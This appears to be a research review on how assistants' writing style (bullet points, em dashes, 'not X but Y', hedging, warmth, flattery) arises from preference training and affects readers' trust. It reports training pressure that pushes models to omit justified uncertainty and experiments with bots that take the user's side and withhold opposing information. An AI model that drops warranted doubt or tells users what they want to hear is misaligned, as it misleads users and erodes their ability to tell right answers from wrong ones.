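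The assistant's training then favours high-scoring answers, while a penalty of strength *β* keeps the assistant from moving too far from its starting point. The two pressures balance when the odds of using bullet points have grown by a factor of e^(0.20 ÷ *β*). With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, this factor is about 7.4. An assistant that used bullet points in 20% of its answers would end up using them in 65%. At half the penalty, it would use them in 93%. Training often stops before reaching this balance, but the calculation shows how a very slight preference in the ratings can lead an assistant to use bullet points in most of its answers.

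Evidence from real reward models fits this account for at least one construction. Peng and colleagues took answers containing "not X, but Y" and changed the order to "Y, not X". Excluding ties, three of the five reward models preferred the original in 68 to 77% of the cases where the construction wasn't needed. A fourth had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth preferred the swapped version. In two public collections of preference data, the chosen answers contained the construction 15% and 27% more often than the rejected ones.

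Language models that act as judges can be just as susceptible to polished phrasing. One answer in the same study said that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won" but because he had completed a redemption. Nobody had suggested the first explanation, and players do get titles by winning. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it to the swapped version because it read "smoothly and passionately". Across the study, neither of the two judges favoured the "not X but Y" construction more when the context called for it.

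Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit goes uncorrected because raters compare two answers at a time. A phrase that sounds thoughtful can win each comparison because the rater doesn't see it many times a week, as a regular user does. This would explain how raters could like every example of a style that users find tiresome.

Reward models also have trouble representing differences in taste. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set, then compared those ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Training on such scores can therefore give every user the same style of answer, even if a third of them would have preferred a different one.

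### Why doubt scores badly

An assistant that learns from ratings learns how confident to sound. Two studies from 2024 gave early evidence that raters push it towards certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined the preference data used to train models and found a bias against texts that expressed uncertainty. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive answers were and found that this affected how many factual errors raters perceived. They also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

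Hedged answers may lose in preference data because they contain less information, since people and models often hedge when they know less. Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied the tone of answers, which makes that explanation less likely. Later in 2024, Leng and colleagues found a similar bias in reward models, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. The reward models tended to give higher scores to answers with statements of high confidence attached, whether or not the answers were good.

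This matters for honesty because a calibrated assistant has to sound unsure some of the time. If unsure answers score lower even when the doubt is justified, the model learns to leave the doubt out, whether or not training also changes its accuracy. The effect on finished models may be modest, though. In Mahapatra's count, 13 models hedged 83% as often as the web on average, and Gemini Flash hedged more often than the web. But a count of hedges can't show whether they appear in the answers that are doubtful.

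Raters' dislike of doubt explains the house style's confidence better than it explains the corporate disclaimers, which the same raters should also dislike. The disclaimers may come from developers' written rules about safety or legal risk.

Instructing a model to be honest can make it use certain phrases more often. UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data, contains 256,000 answers, each written under a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness or honesty. Its definition of honesty includes knowing one's limits and expressing uncertainty. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that models used "rather than" more often when told to be honest than when told to be helpful. Because the instructions were assigned at random, they very likely caused the difference. The phrase often disclaims a stronger statement, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". That can be a real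 statement of limits, but a model can also write it where nobody would have assumed the stronger claim.

### Em dashes and markdown

Many people treat the em dash, the long dash, as a sign of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) links models' use of it to markdown, a set of plain-text symbols that software displays as headings, bullet points and bold type. Markdown uses dashes to separate items and sections, and it is common in the technical web pages that models learn from. Freeburg theorizes that models learn to mark structure everywhere, and that the em dash is the only structural mark that also belongs in ordinary prose.

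Freeburg asked twelve models for essays on ten everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to write only prose, without markdown. The instruction removed almost all the headings, bullet points and bold type, but several models kept using dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 dashes per 1,000 words before the instruction and 9.1 after it. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, while Meta's Llama models used none.

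That the dashes survived fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since an instruction about markdown doesn't cover punctuation. The differences between companies are better evidence that later training matters, because the companies probably start from similar web text. Freeburg also compared a base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its trained version. The base model used 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words and the trained one used none. Freeburg interprets this as a small tendency that training can amplify or remove, but the eight human essays used for comparison averaged 3.2, so 0.49 is weak evidence that base models lean towards dashes. Freeburg didn't test the claim that human raters prefer text with dashes. According to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the company has adjusted ChatGPT's use of dashes in response to users, so a company can at least change the habit deliberately.

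Mahapatra found that 13 models used em dashes at only 18% of the web rate on average, which contradicts the popular complaint that AI overuses them. The choice of models probably explains most of the conflict. Four of the 13 were Llama models and most of the others were small, while GPT-4o mini used more dashes than the web sample. Human writers vary even more than models do. The human essays in Freeburg's comparison ranged from 0.3 to 17.1 dashes per 1,000 words, so a reader who treats dashes as proof of AI will wrongly accuse some people.

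### "Not X but Y"

The other well-known habit is to reject one description and offer a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, gives this as a typical example from chatbots and motivational posts, and calls it epanorthosis, the classical rhetorical term for correcting oneself for effect.

The construction has a proper use. If someone has just called Titan the largest moon in the solar system, "It's not Titan but Ganymede" is a natural reply. Peng and colleagues therefore sorted 307 uses by commercial models according to whether the context made the rejected idea worth considering and whether rejecting it gave the reader any information. Only four uses were faulty, but 53% were unnecessary, compared with 33% of 33 human uses. The five commercial models also used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as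 the human writers did for the same amount of text.

In English, the excess depends on the kind of writing. Boggia compared Claude models with human texts in seven genres and found about twice the human rate in speeches (33.5 against 14.9 per 10,000 words), but far less than the human rate in informal answers to questions (1.3 against 8.2). Neither result would remain significant after correcting for the seven comparisons. The detector may also overcount in human texts. In a check on Italian text, 82% of its detections in model writing were real examples, compared with 17% in human writing, where it mostly flagged ordinary uses of "but". If the English detector makes similar errors, the true human rate in informal answers is nearer 8.2 × 0.17 = 1.4, which would almost eliminate the shortfall there, and the excess in speeches is larger than measured.

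Boggia attributes the habit mainly to promotional text on the web and to raters who like emphatic answers. But Boggia infers this from research on single words and doesn't compare a base model with a trained one. The experiments on reducing the habit, all in Italian, provide more direct evidence. Human writers in those experiments used the figure about 12 to 14 times per 10,000 words.

| Method | Uses per 10,000 words before | After |
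|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Second pass to rewrite the draft | 59.9 | 0 |
| Preference training on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |

Preference training taught the model to rank the plain version above the emphatic one in its training pairs, but the model kept writing the emphatic one. Supervised fine-tuning nearly eliminated the rhetorical figure, including uses that a human writer would keep. The fine-tuning used an adapter, a small set of added parameters whose influence a developer can turn up or down. With the adapter at three-quarters strength, argumentative essays had 12.3 uses, close to the human rate. In promotional text, uses rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at quarter strength before falling. Boggia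 checked only informally whether the texts kept their meaning.

A cruder approach is to block the wording as the model writes. *Antislop* (2025), by Paech, Roush and colleagues, presents a toolkit for removing repetitive phrases that includes search patterns for "not X, but Y". Blocking that pattern would remove useful contrasts, such as the correction about Ganymede, along with empty ones, such as the journey of transformation. The model may also switch to other ways of drawing contrasts. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6-sol revise papers it had written from 2019 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. The new phrases seldom replaced the old ones in the same sentences, so the model was adding contrasts elsewhere.

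### When assistants rewrite human text

People also run their own writing through these models. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish texts written by people. The part of the study on writing style used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT. Rewriting reduced the variance in their complexity by 21 to 50%, depending on the texts and the model. Because variance is a squared quantity, this means that unusually simple or elaborate texts moved closer to the average, with the typical distance from it falling by about 11 to 29%.

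The same narrowing seems to be happening in published writing. Sourati and colleagues followed Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts from 2018 and found that variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. Months with more AI-written text tended to come before drops in variance in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news. The abstracts were already growing more uniform before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole cause, but the trend sped up afterwards.

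The rewritten texts mostly kept their content, and 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. But Boggia warns that embeddings are poor at detecting small changes of meaning. Dropping "probably" from a sentence may hardly change the score, so a rewrite could score high and still sound more certain than its author was.

Counting words and constructions can't show whether any of this affects readers' trust. Peng and colleagues judged the Mandarin construction by linguistic criteria and leave its effect on readers to a separate study. Zamaraeva and colleagues came closer by studying annoyance, though readers can find a phrase annoying and still believe the sentence it appears in. Two experienced researchers, both co-authors of the paper, marked uses of "rather than" that annoyed them, without knowing where each came from. They marked almost none from 2019 and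 about one in ten from 2026, and seldom agreed on which ones.

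## Experiments on fluent, friendly and corporate wording

Researchers test how style affects trust by having people read a bot's answers or chat with it, and varying its style between groups. All participants know they are dealing with a machine, so the groups can't differ because one style revealed it. An experiment with only correct answers can reveal a trust penalty, and one with only false answers can reveal a misplaced trust bonus. Measuring the discrimination gap requires both correct and false answers, which few experiments include.

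### Fluent and wrong, curt and right

In an experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, a chatbot gave either correct or invented information about *The Lord of the Rings*, in either fluent or curt language. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot with wrong information as highly as a curt one with correct answers.

That suggests a misplaced trust bonus large enough to cancel the cost of being wrong. But the comparison involves only two of the four combinations, and the discrimination gap depends on all four. These made-up ratings, out of 100, show three ways in which fluent wrong answers could tie with curt correct ones:

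| What happens | Curt, wrong | Curt, correct | Fluent, wrong | Fluent, correct | Gap when curt | Gap when fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency raises all ratings equally | 40 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Fluency mostly helps wrong answers | 40 | 60 | 60 | 65 | 20 | 5 |
| Readers respond to neither fluency nor accuracy | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The university attributes the tie to fluent language, which fits the first two rows but not the third. Fluency makes readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones only in the second row. The topic may matter too, since someone who hasn't read Tolkien can't recognise an invented detail and loses nothing by believing it.

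A change in the gap is also harder to detect than a change in average trust. Suppose researchers assign 250 people to each of the four combinations. They estimate the average effect of fluency by comparing 500 people with another 500, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 standard deviations. They estimate the change in the gap by subtracting one difference from another, and each difference compares only 250 people with another 250, so the standard error doubles to about 0.13. They would need four times as many people to estimate the change in the gap as precisely as the average effect. An experiment can therefore show that people trust a style more without showing whether they have become worse at spotting errors.

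Clearer prose doesn't always increase trust. In an early comparison, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge texts by human authors and by language models. People rated the AI texts as clearer and more engaging, but found the two kinds about equally credible and rated their sources as equally competent and trustworthy. The interface showing the text made no difference. However, the texts also differed in content, so weaker content in the AI texts could have hidden a benefit from their clearer writing.

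### A chatty manner

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested the effect of giving false health advice in a conversational manner. They told 477 American adults that they were introducing a new AI health assistant for them to try, but its answers came from a prepared script. The answers contained false claims, including that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

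*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, describes two versions of an assistant that made equally false claims. One version greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter. People trusted it more than the other version, which had none of these features.

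Liao and Sundar explain the bonus by the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and don't detect emotions. The chatty manner weakened this belief, and people who held it less strongly trusted the assistant more. The manner seems to have raised trust only by removing a reason for distrust, since according to Век it did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective.

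The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers assigned the chatty manner at random, but they could only measure what people believed about machines. Someone who already liked the assistant might have rated it as both less mechanical and more trustworthy. The researchers also can't tell how much of the effect came from the wording, because the chatty assistant had the greetings, the memory and the typing effect all at once.

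Participants also differed in whether and how they could check the claims. Some had no way to check, some saw a verification cue but couldn't act on it, some had to click a button to check, and some could choose whether to check. The cue alone made almost no difference. People who checked found the claims much less credible and trusted the assistant less. Those who chose to check may have been more sceptical to begin with, but that can't explain the result among people who had to check.

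When people could choose whether to use the verification button, only 61 of 122 did. A Dutch study of conversational search similarly found that some users always check facts and others never do. If only half of users check, the button leaves the other half with any false belief the assistant's manner encouraged. All the tested claims were false, so checking always counted against the assistant. If the researchers had included true claims, they could have seen whether checking also restores trust in correct answers, which would widen the discrimination gap further.

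In February 2024, researchers in Germany ran a related experiment with correct information. They asked 1,059 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. The participants then read an explanation from either a chatbot called ChatAI or a scientist called Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. Some saw the text appear gradually with typing indicators, as in a live chat, while others saw it all at once, under headings. The content was equivalent in all four versions.

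People found the live chat more objective, trustworthy and credible than the block of text with headings, whether a chatbot or a scientist had supplied the information. The researchers had expected the live chat to make the source seem less objective, on the theory that people consider machines impartial and that typing makes a machine seem more human. The information was correct, so people trusted accurate answers less when they came as a block of text with headings. The experiment doesn't show whether the gradual display or the headings made the difference, and many assistants use both.

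The format changed perceived objectivity about as much as the source did, with standardised coefficients of 0.19 and 0.18, which both correspond to a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that an immediate reply seems to leave less time for inventing something misleading. That reasoning makes sense for a person typing, but a chatbot can produce a false sentence as quickly as a true one.

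The source label affected people's ratings even when the style stayed the same. On scales from 1 to 7, people rated the chatbot 5.11 for trustworthiness and the scientist 5.64. They rated the same information 4.96 for credibility when it was attributed to the chatbot and 5.38 when it was attributed to the scientist. Part of that difference is respect for a professor, so it overstates how much less people would trust an AI than an ordinary human writer.

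The two experiments' results conflict on why a conversational format works. In the German experiment, perceived objectivity statistically accounted for almost all of the source's effect on credibility, but in the American experiment, a chatty manner did not change perceived objectivity. The German analysis may overstate the importance of objectivity, because participants' ratings of objectivity and credibility were so closely related (a coefficient of 0.86) that both may reflect one general impression.

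A conversational manner raised trust in false health advice in one experiment and in correct health information in another. Equal increases would leave the gap in trust between correct and false information unchanged, but the experiments used different scripts, countries and questionnaires, so the sizes of the increases can't be compared directly.

Two further experiments suggest that a warm or human manner may narrow the gap between people's reactions to right and wrong answers. In one, customer service agents sometimes made up information. The more human an agent seemed to people, the more satisfied they were with the service, and the less these errors reduced their satisfaction. However, satisfaction with a service is only loosely related to trust in a claim. In the Dutch study of conversational search, people agreed more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warm. Agreement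 is closer to reliance than satisfaction is. The gap would stay the same only if warmth increased agreement with correct answers by as much.

### Flattery and taking the user's side

Friendliness can backfire when it looks like an attempt to please. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) separated how a chatbot speaks from how willing it is to agree. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a bot based on GPT-4o for about six minutes. They chose this topic because opinion was fairly evenly split, with 45% of people in a preliminary survey in favour and 40% against.

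Every bot began with a balanced overview and then asked for the user's opinion. Some bots then took the user's side, stressing only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics. Others kept presenting both sides. Within each group, some bots praised the user with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and others used a neutral, professional style.

Afterwards, people rated how far the bot had seemed artificial, insincere or eager to please. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get a score for perceived authenticity, which is close to what this report calls perceived sincerity. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

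| Manner | Takes the user's side | Presents both sides | Advantage of presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 | +0.48 |
| Neutral and professional | 4.09 | 3.71 | −0.38 |

The bot that presented both sides was more candid, since the other withheld half of the information it had been given, so the last column is a kind of discrimination gap for sincerity. People scored the candid bot higher when the bots paid compliments, but scored the one that told them what they wanted to hear higher when the bots wrote in a professional style. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one sign of friendliness at face value but suspect a strategy when they notice two. If so, heavy praise helps readers notice pandering, while a sober style can make it look like honest agreement.

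The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the two rows is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but it explains only about 2% of the variation in the scores, and the researchers planned the experiment to detect an effect nearly twice as large. They also describe the difference between the two complimentary bots as significant, but their reported standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.09. For the neutral bots, the implied p-value is about 0.19. Flattery probably changes how people react to agreement. It is much less certain that people find a sober flatterer more sincere than a sober and balanced adviser.

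The participants also barely noticed the compliments. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the complimentary bots 4.97 for warmth, friendliness and praise, and the neutral ones 4.81. In a pilot with 98 people, the scores had been 5.22 and 4.52. Stronger flattery might have had a larger effect, but flattery this weak also makes it more likely that the result was a fluke.

The estimates for trust are indirect. Compliments raised social presence, the feeling of being in contact with somebody, from 3.56 to 4.10. Each extra point of social presence went with about 0.3 points more trust, measured by how reliable, informed and expert the bot seemed. Compliments therefore added an estimated 0.54 × 0.3 ≈ 0.16 points to trust through social presence. They added an estimated 0.27 points by making people feel that the bot cared. But the effect of taking the user's side on trust, through how authentic the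 bot seemed, was 0.16 points lower when the bot was complimentary than when it was neutral. These effects are all small on a scale of 1 to 7, and like the explanation of the chatty health assistant, the estimates assume that the feelings people reported caused their trust.

Presenting both sides also left people more irritated and more inclined to look for flaws (2.75 against 2.09 on a combined measure), the largest effect in the experiment. Readers may therefore react against what an honest answer tells them, however it is worded, and a developer who looked only at trust scores could mistake that reaction for a dislike of the style.

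On average, people's opinions of self-driving cars hardly changed. But the average is a poor measure of the agreeable bots' influence, because they would have pushed supporters and sceptics in opposite directions and the shifts would cancel out.

### Politeness, jokes and a positive tone

"Friendly" covers several habits, and they don't all have the same effect. Jonas and Taddicken's *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy?* describes two German studies that recorded people's moment-by-moment reactions to a voice assistant explaining science. People rated its empathic remarks as more trustworthy, but its jokes briefly lowered their ratings of its trustworthiness. The researchers link this drop to a cultural expectation that science should sound neutral. Written jokes might have a different effect, since a voice also conveys timing and intonation.

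In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people work through a difficult quiz with chatbots that differed in etiquette. Those with the polite chatbot were less susceptible to its hallucinations, the reverse of what happened with the chatty health assistant. This may be because small talk encourages people to relax, while a polite suggestion leaves them free to disagree. But people with the polite chatbot may also have resisted its correct answers. The benefit is real only if they kept accepting those, which would mean that politeness widened the discrimination gap.

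Tone and content are hard to separate when a chatbot's replies aren't scripted. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate, then used software to score the tone and formality of its replies. People found replies with a more positive tone more credible. But ChatGPT's replies may well sound more positive when they confirm a claim than when they reject one. People who already believed the claim would then rate the positive reply as more credible because it agreed with them.

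How credible people found the replies depended mainly on their age and on whether they accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate news and already knew ChatGPT. The replies themselves mattered less. A friendly manner also did little to change people's decisions in *Personalized to Persuade*.

Experiments that present one script in two tones miss another way friendliness can mislead, because a real assistant's content may change along with its tone. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to be warm made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on consequential tasks. Users could therefore trust a warmer assistant more even though it is less accurate.

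### Corporate wording

There is little evidence on how corporate wording affects trust. A direct test would give people correct and incorrect answers, each in plain and in corporate wording, and compare how much they trust each version. Such tests are hard to find. The closest experiments each include one or two features of corporate wording, such as an impersonal tone or a stock disclaimer.

The neutral bots in the self-driving car experiment were told to write in an impersonal, professional style, without emotion or praise, and to use concise, structured language. Averaged over both kinds of answer, they scored 3.90 for authenticity, and the complimentary bots scored 3.79. The professional style therefore showed no sign of making the bots seem less sincere overall, although people felt less as if they were in contact with somebody. But company statements tend to be upbeat, and these bots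 never were. A chatbot that thanked people for their valued question in the same impersonal prose might do worse, but Sun and Wang didn't test that.

The psychologist Shane Littrell studies receptivity to corporate jargon, meaning how impressive people find empty business language. If receptivity varies from reader to reader, the same corporate-sounding answer could raise one person's trust and lower another's, leaving an average effect near zero. But employees may have reasons to be impressed by a manager's jargon that don't apply to a chatbot's, so the findings may not carry over.

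A more careful experiment tested the stock disclaimer. In October 2023, the German researchers who later compared live chat with static text showed 508 adults a conversation about the same sunscreen. About half also saw a notice that nobody knew which data the chatbot had drawn on and that the data might be of poor quality. Assistants such as ChatGPT carry similar notices ("ChatGPT can make mistakes"). All the information in the conversation was correct, so any loss of trust from the notice would be a trust penalty.

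The notice had little effect. Trustworthiness fell by about 0.14 standard deviations and credibility by 0.12, and neither change was statistically significant. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.2, which was significant but smaller than the 0.3 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest change worth caring about. For trustworthiness, the data fit anything from no effect to a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations, so a large drop is unlikely. People's trust was far more closely related to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the notice.

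One reason may be that many people paid no attention to the notice. More than half of participants (55%) failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources. The result was still not significant among the rest, but they numbered only about 230, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. The researchers also suggest that the notice was too general, or that the advice fitted what people already believed and gave them no reason to think about its source.

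A notice that people overlook does little to reduce their trust in an honest assistant, but it can't alert them to errors either. This notice was also separate from the chatbot's answer. Assistants often put disclaimers inside the answer, where they take time to read and are part of what the chatbot says, so they could irritate people more than a line at the edge of the screen.

Another experiment, with 419 participants, did include wrong answers. Participants judged genuine content, minor hallucinations and major hallucinations, and some were first warned that language models can make things up. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of both kinds of hallucination but had no significant effect on that of genuine content. If that pattern is right, the warning widened the gap in perceived accuracy between genuine and hallucinated content.

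The German result is compatible with this. The German participants judged only correct information, so they had no errors to notice, and in the other experiment a warning made no significant difference to correct content either. A warning may work by prompting people to look harder at a text, which lowers their trust only if they find something wrong. But a significant effect on wrong answers and a non-significant one on right answers can occur even when the two effects are similar in size, so the two changes must be compared directly to test whether the warning widened the gap between right and wrong answers. Even when it works, a general warning leaves readers to find the errors themselves, while a hedge on a single claim can point to a likely one.

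## Experiments on hedging and confident wording

An assistant can hedge because it is uncertain, or it can hedge as a habit of style, writing "I think" in every answer or in a random third of them. Whether honest uncertainty makes people trust an assistant less depends on which answers it hedges.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, hedges 30 of them, and gets 80 of the 100 right. A reader rates their trust in each hedged answer at 50 out of 100 and in each plain answer at 93.

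| Where the hedges fall | Hedged answers that are right | Plain answers that are right | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the most doubtful answers | 15 of 30 | 65 of 70 | 85 | 61 | 24 |
| At random | 24 of 30 | 56 of 70 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

In both rows, the reader's average trust across all 100 answers is 80, which matches the assistant's accuracy, so hedging doesn't have to lower overall trust. But random hedges make the reader doubt 24 right answers for no reason, and the discrimination gap stays at zero.

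If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and an honest hedge conveys that, the reader should trust it less, even if it later turns out to be right. A fall in trust after a hedge is a penalty only when the answer needed no hedge, or when the reader doubts the answer more than the hedge warrants.

### Random hedges can still help

An early experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), added hedges to AI answers at random, whether or not the answers were correct. Its 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half contained an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". A third group saw no hedges, and a fourth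 answered without the search engine.

The first-person hedges made people less confident in the engine's answers and less likely to agree with them. People who saw these hedges also answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The difference between the two types could be chance, so these results don't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear".

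It may seem odd that random hedges made people more accurate. The likely explanation is that people could use any other source they liked, and an engine that is right half the time is easy to beat. Suppose that people who check for themselves get 70% of the questions right, and that hedges lead them to check an extra 20% of the answers:

**change in accuracy = share of extra checks × (accuracy of checking − accuracy of the assistant)**

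Accuracy rises by 0.2 × (70 − 50) = 4 points with an assistant that is right 50% of the time, and falls by 4 points with one that is right 90% of the time. Random hedges help people using a bad assistant and can harm people using a good one, so the benefit Kim and colleagues found may not carry over to assistants that are usually right.

### What models know and readers can't see

An assistant could do better than hedging at random if it could detect which of its answers were doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether models can do this and whether readers can tell from the models' explanations. They asked 301 Americans to rate how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o were to be right, then calculated how often a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 59 to 60% for people who read the models' ordinary explanations, and 75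 to 78% for the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their internal confidence. People's confidence in the answers rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", for every model and type of question. Readers respond to hedges, so the models' ordinary explanations could have given them a better idea of how confident the models were.

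The explanations also varied in length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement. Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (54%) than with the bare statement (57%). A long justification after an honest hedge could therefore undo part of the hedge's effect, even if it doesn't help readers judge the answer.

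To estimate the effect of honest hedging, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose hedging consistently matched its confidence. The researchers had also chosen questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so low-confidence answers were more common than they would be in ordinary use.

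Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge its answers better, but it didn't make their own choices on the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who doubted an answer could look it up. Accurate hedges help readers decide when to check another source, which is useful only if they have one.

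### Hedges on the right answers and the wrong ones

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether hedging makes people doubt correct answers. It used recordings of a game in which a person describes a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 has to find it among 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the model picks. If two pieces fit "pink spiral", the model may pick the wrong one and report that it has placed the pink spiral.

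The researchers showed such exchanges to 210 British adults, recruited through the research platform Prolific. These raters judged whether the model had picked the right piece and chose whether to accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The placements were the same for everyone, and only about 36% of them were correct. Each rater saw one of five versions:

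| What raters saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The same description, with hedges on wrong placements only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The same description, with hedges based on the model's own estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
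| The original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

Raters could not tell from the original messages whether the assistant was right or wrong. A precise description of what it did helped a good deal, even without hedging, because raters could compare it with the instruction. Readers can't make that check when an assistant only repeats their own words smoothly.

In the third version, the researchers used the correct solutions to hedge 36 wrong placements, about half of the total, and no correct ones. Acceptance of those 36 fell from 59% to 34%, a statistically significant drop. Acceptance of correct placements fell from 79% to 74%, which was not significant. Well-placed hedges therefore made raters' judgments about as accurate as seeing the board did. No real assistant can hedge this way, because doing so requires knowing which answers are wrong.

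The fourth version was more realistic. The researchers asked the model separately how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the right one, and added a hedge when it spread its belief widely. This put hedges on 29 wrong placements and 13 correct ones:

| Type of placement | Accepted without the hedges | Accepted with the hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and hedged (29) | 57% | 41% |
| Correct and hedged (13) | 87% | 49% |
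| Wrong and not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Correct and not hedged | 69% | 72% |

If one reader judged each hedged placement once, the expected cost and benefit would be:

- **correct acceptances lost:** 13 × (0.87 − 0.49) = 4.9
- **errors avoided:** 29 × (0.57 − 0.41) = 4.6

Hedging led raters to accept about 1.1 fewer correct placements for each wrong one it kept them from accepting, even though more than two-thirds of the hedges were on wrong placements. A hedge reduced acceptance of correct placements more than twice as much as it reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Raters were more willing to accept these correct placements before the hedge was added, so there was more trust to lose.

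The sum leaves out the errors without hedges, which raters accepted slightly more often than before. They may have taken the absence of a hedge as reassurance. The evidence for that is mixed, because acceptance of unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37% when the researchers placed the hedges themselves. The overall acceptance rates include these side effects. At those rates, among 100 placements, 36 correct and 64 wrong, the hedges would lose 36 × 0.185 = 6.7 correct acceptances and prevent 64 × 0.069 = 4.4 errors, or about 1.5 correct acceptances lost for each error prevented.

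These ratios are rough. The fall in acceptance of hedged errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), and neither were the overall changes. The researchers didn't separately test the large fall for hedged correct placements, which is based on only 13 placements. The difference between the two ways of placing hedges is better supported. The gap was significantly smaller, by 27 points, with the model's hedges than with the researchers'.

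### How precise does a hedge have to be?

The precision of a set of hedges is the share that fall on errors, here 29 out of 42, or 69%. With the drops of 16 points on hedged errors and 38 on hedged correct answers, the hedges avoid as many errors as they lose correct acceptances when

**precision × 16 = (1 − precision) × 38**

which gives a precision of 70%. The model's hedges just missed this mark. They came that close mainly because the model was wrong so often. Even hedges placed at random would have had a precision of 64%.

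Useful hedging is much harder for an accurate assistant. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if GPT-5.5 hedged its less certain half of placements in this game, it would hedge 68% of its errors and 41% of its correct placements. Suppose an assistant hedged at the same rates but was right 90% of the time. In 100 answers, it would hedge about 7 of its 10 errors and 37 of its 90 correct answers. If readers reacted as they did in the puzzle experiment, they would accept about one fewer wrong answer and about 14 fewer correct ones. For its hedges to prevent more errors than they caused, the assistant would need to hedge far less often and choose far better which answers to hedge.

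However, errors and lost acceptances don't necessarily matter equally. More than half of the raters who declined a placement in the fourth version asked for an explanation or gave a clearer instruction. In those cases, the lost acceptance added one more message. Avoiding one error might justify 14 needless checks when the question is about a drug dose, but probably not when it's about the number of Saturn's moons.

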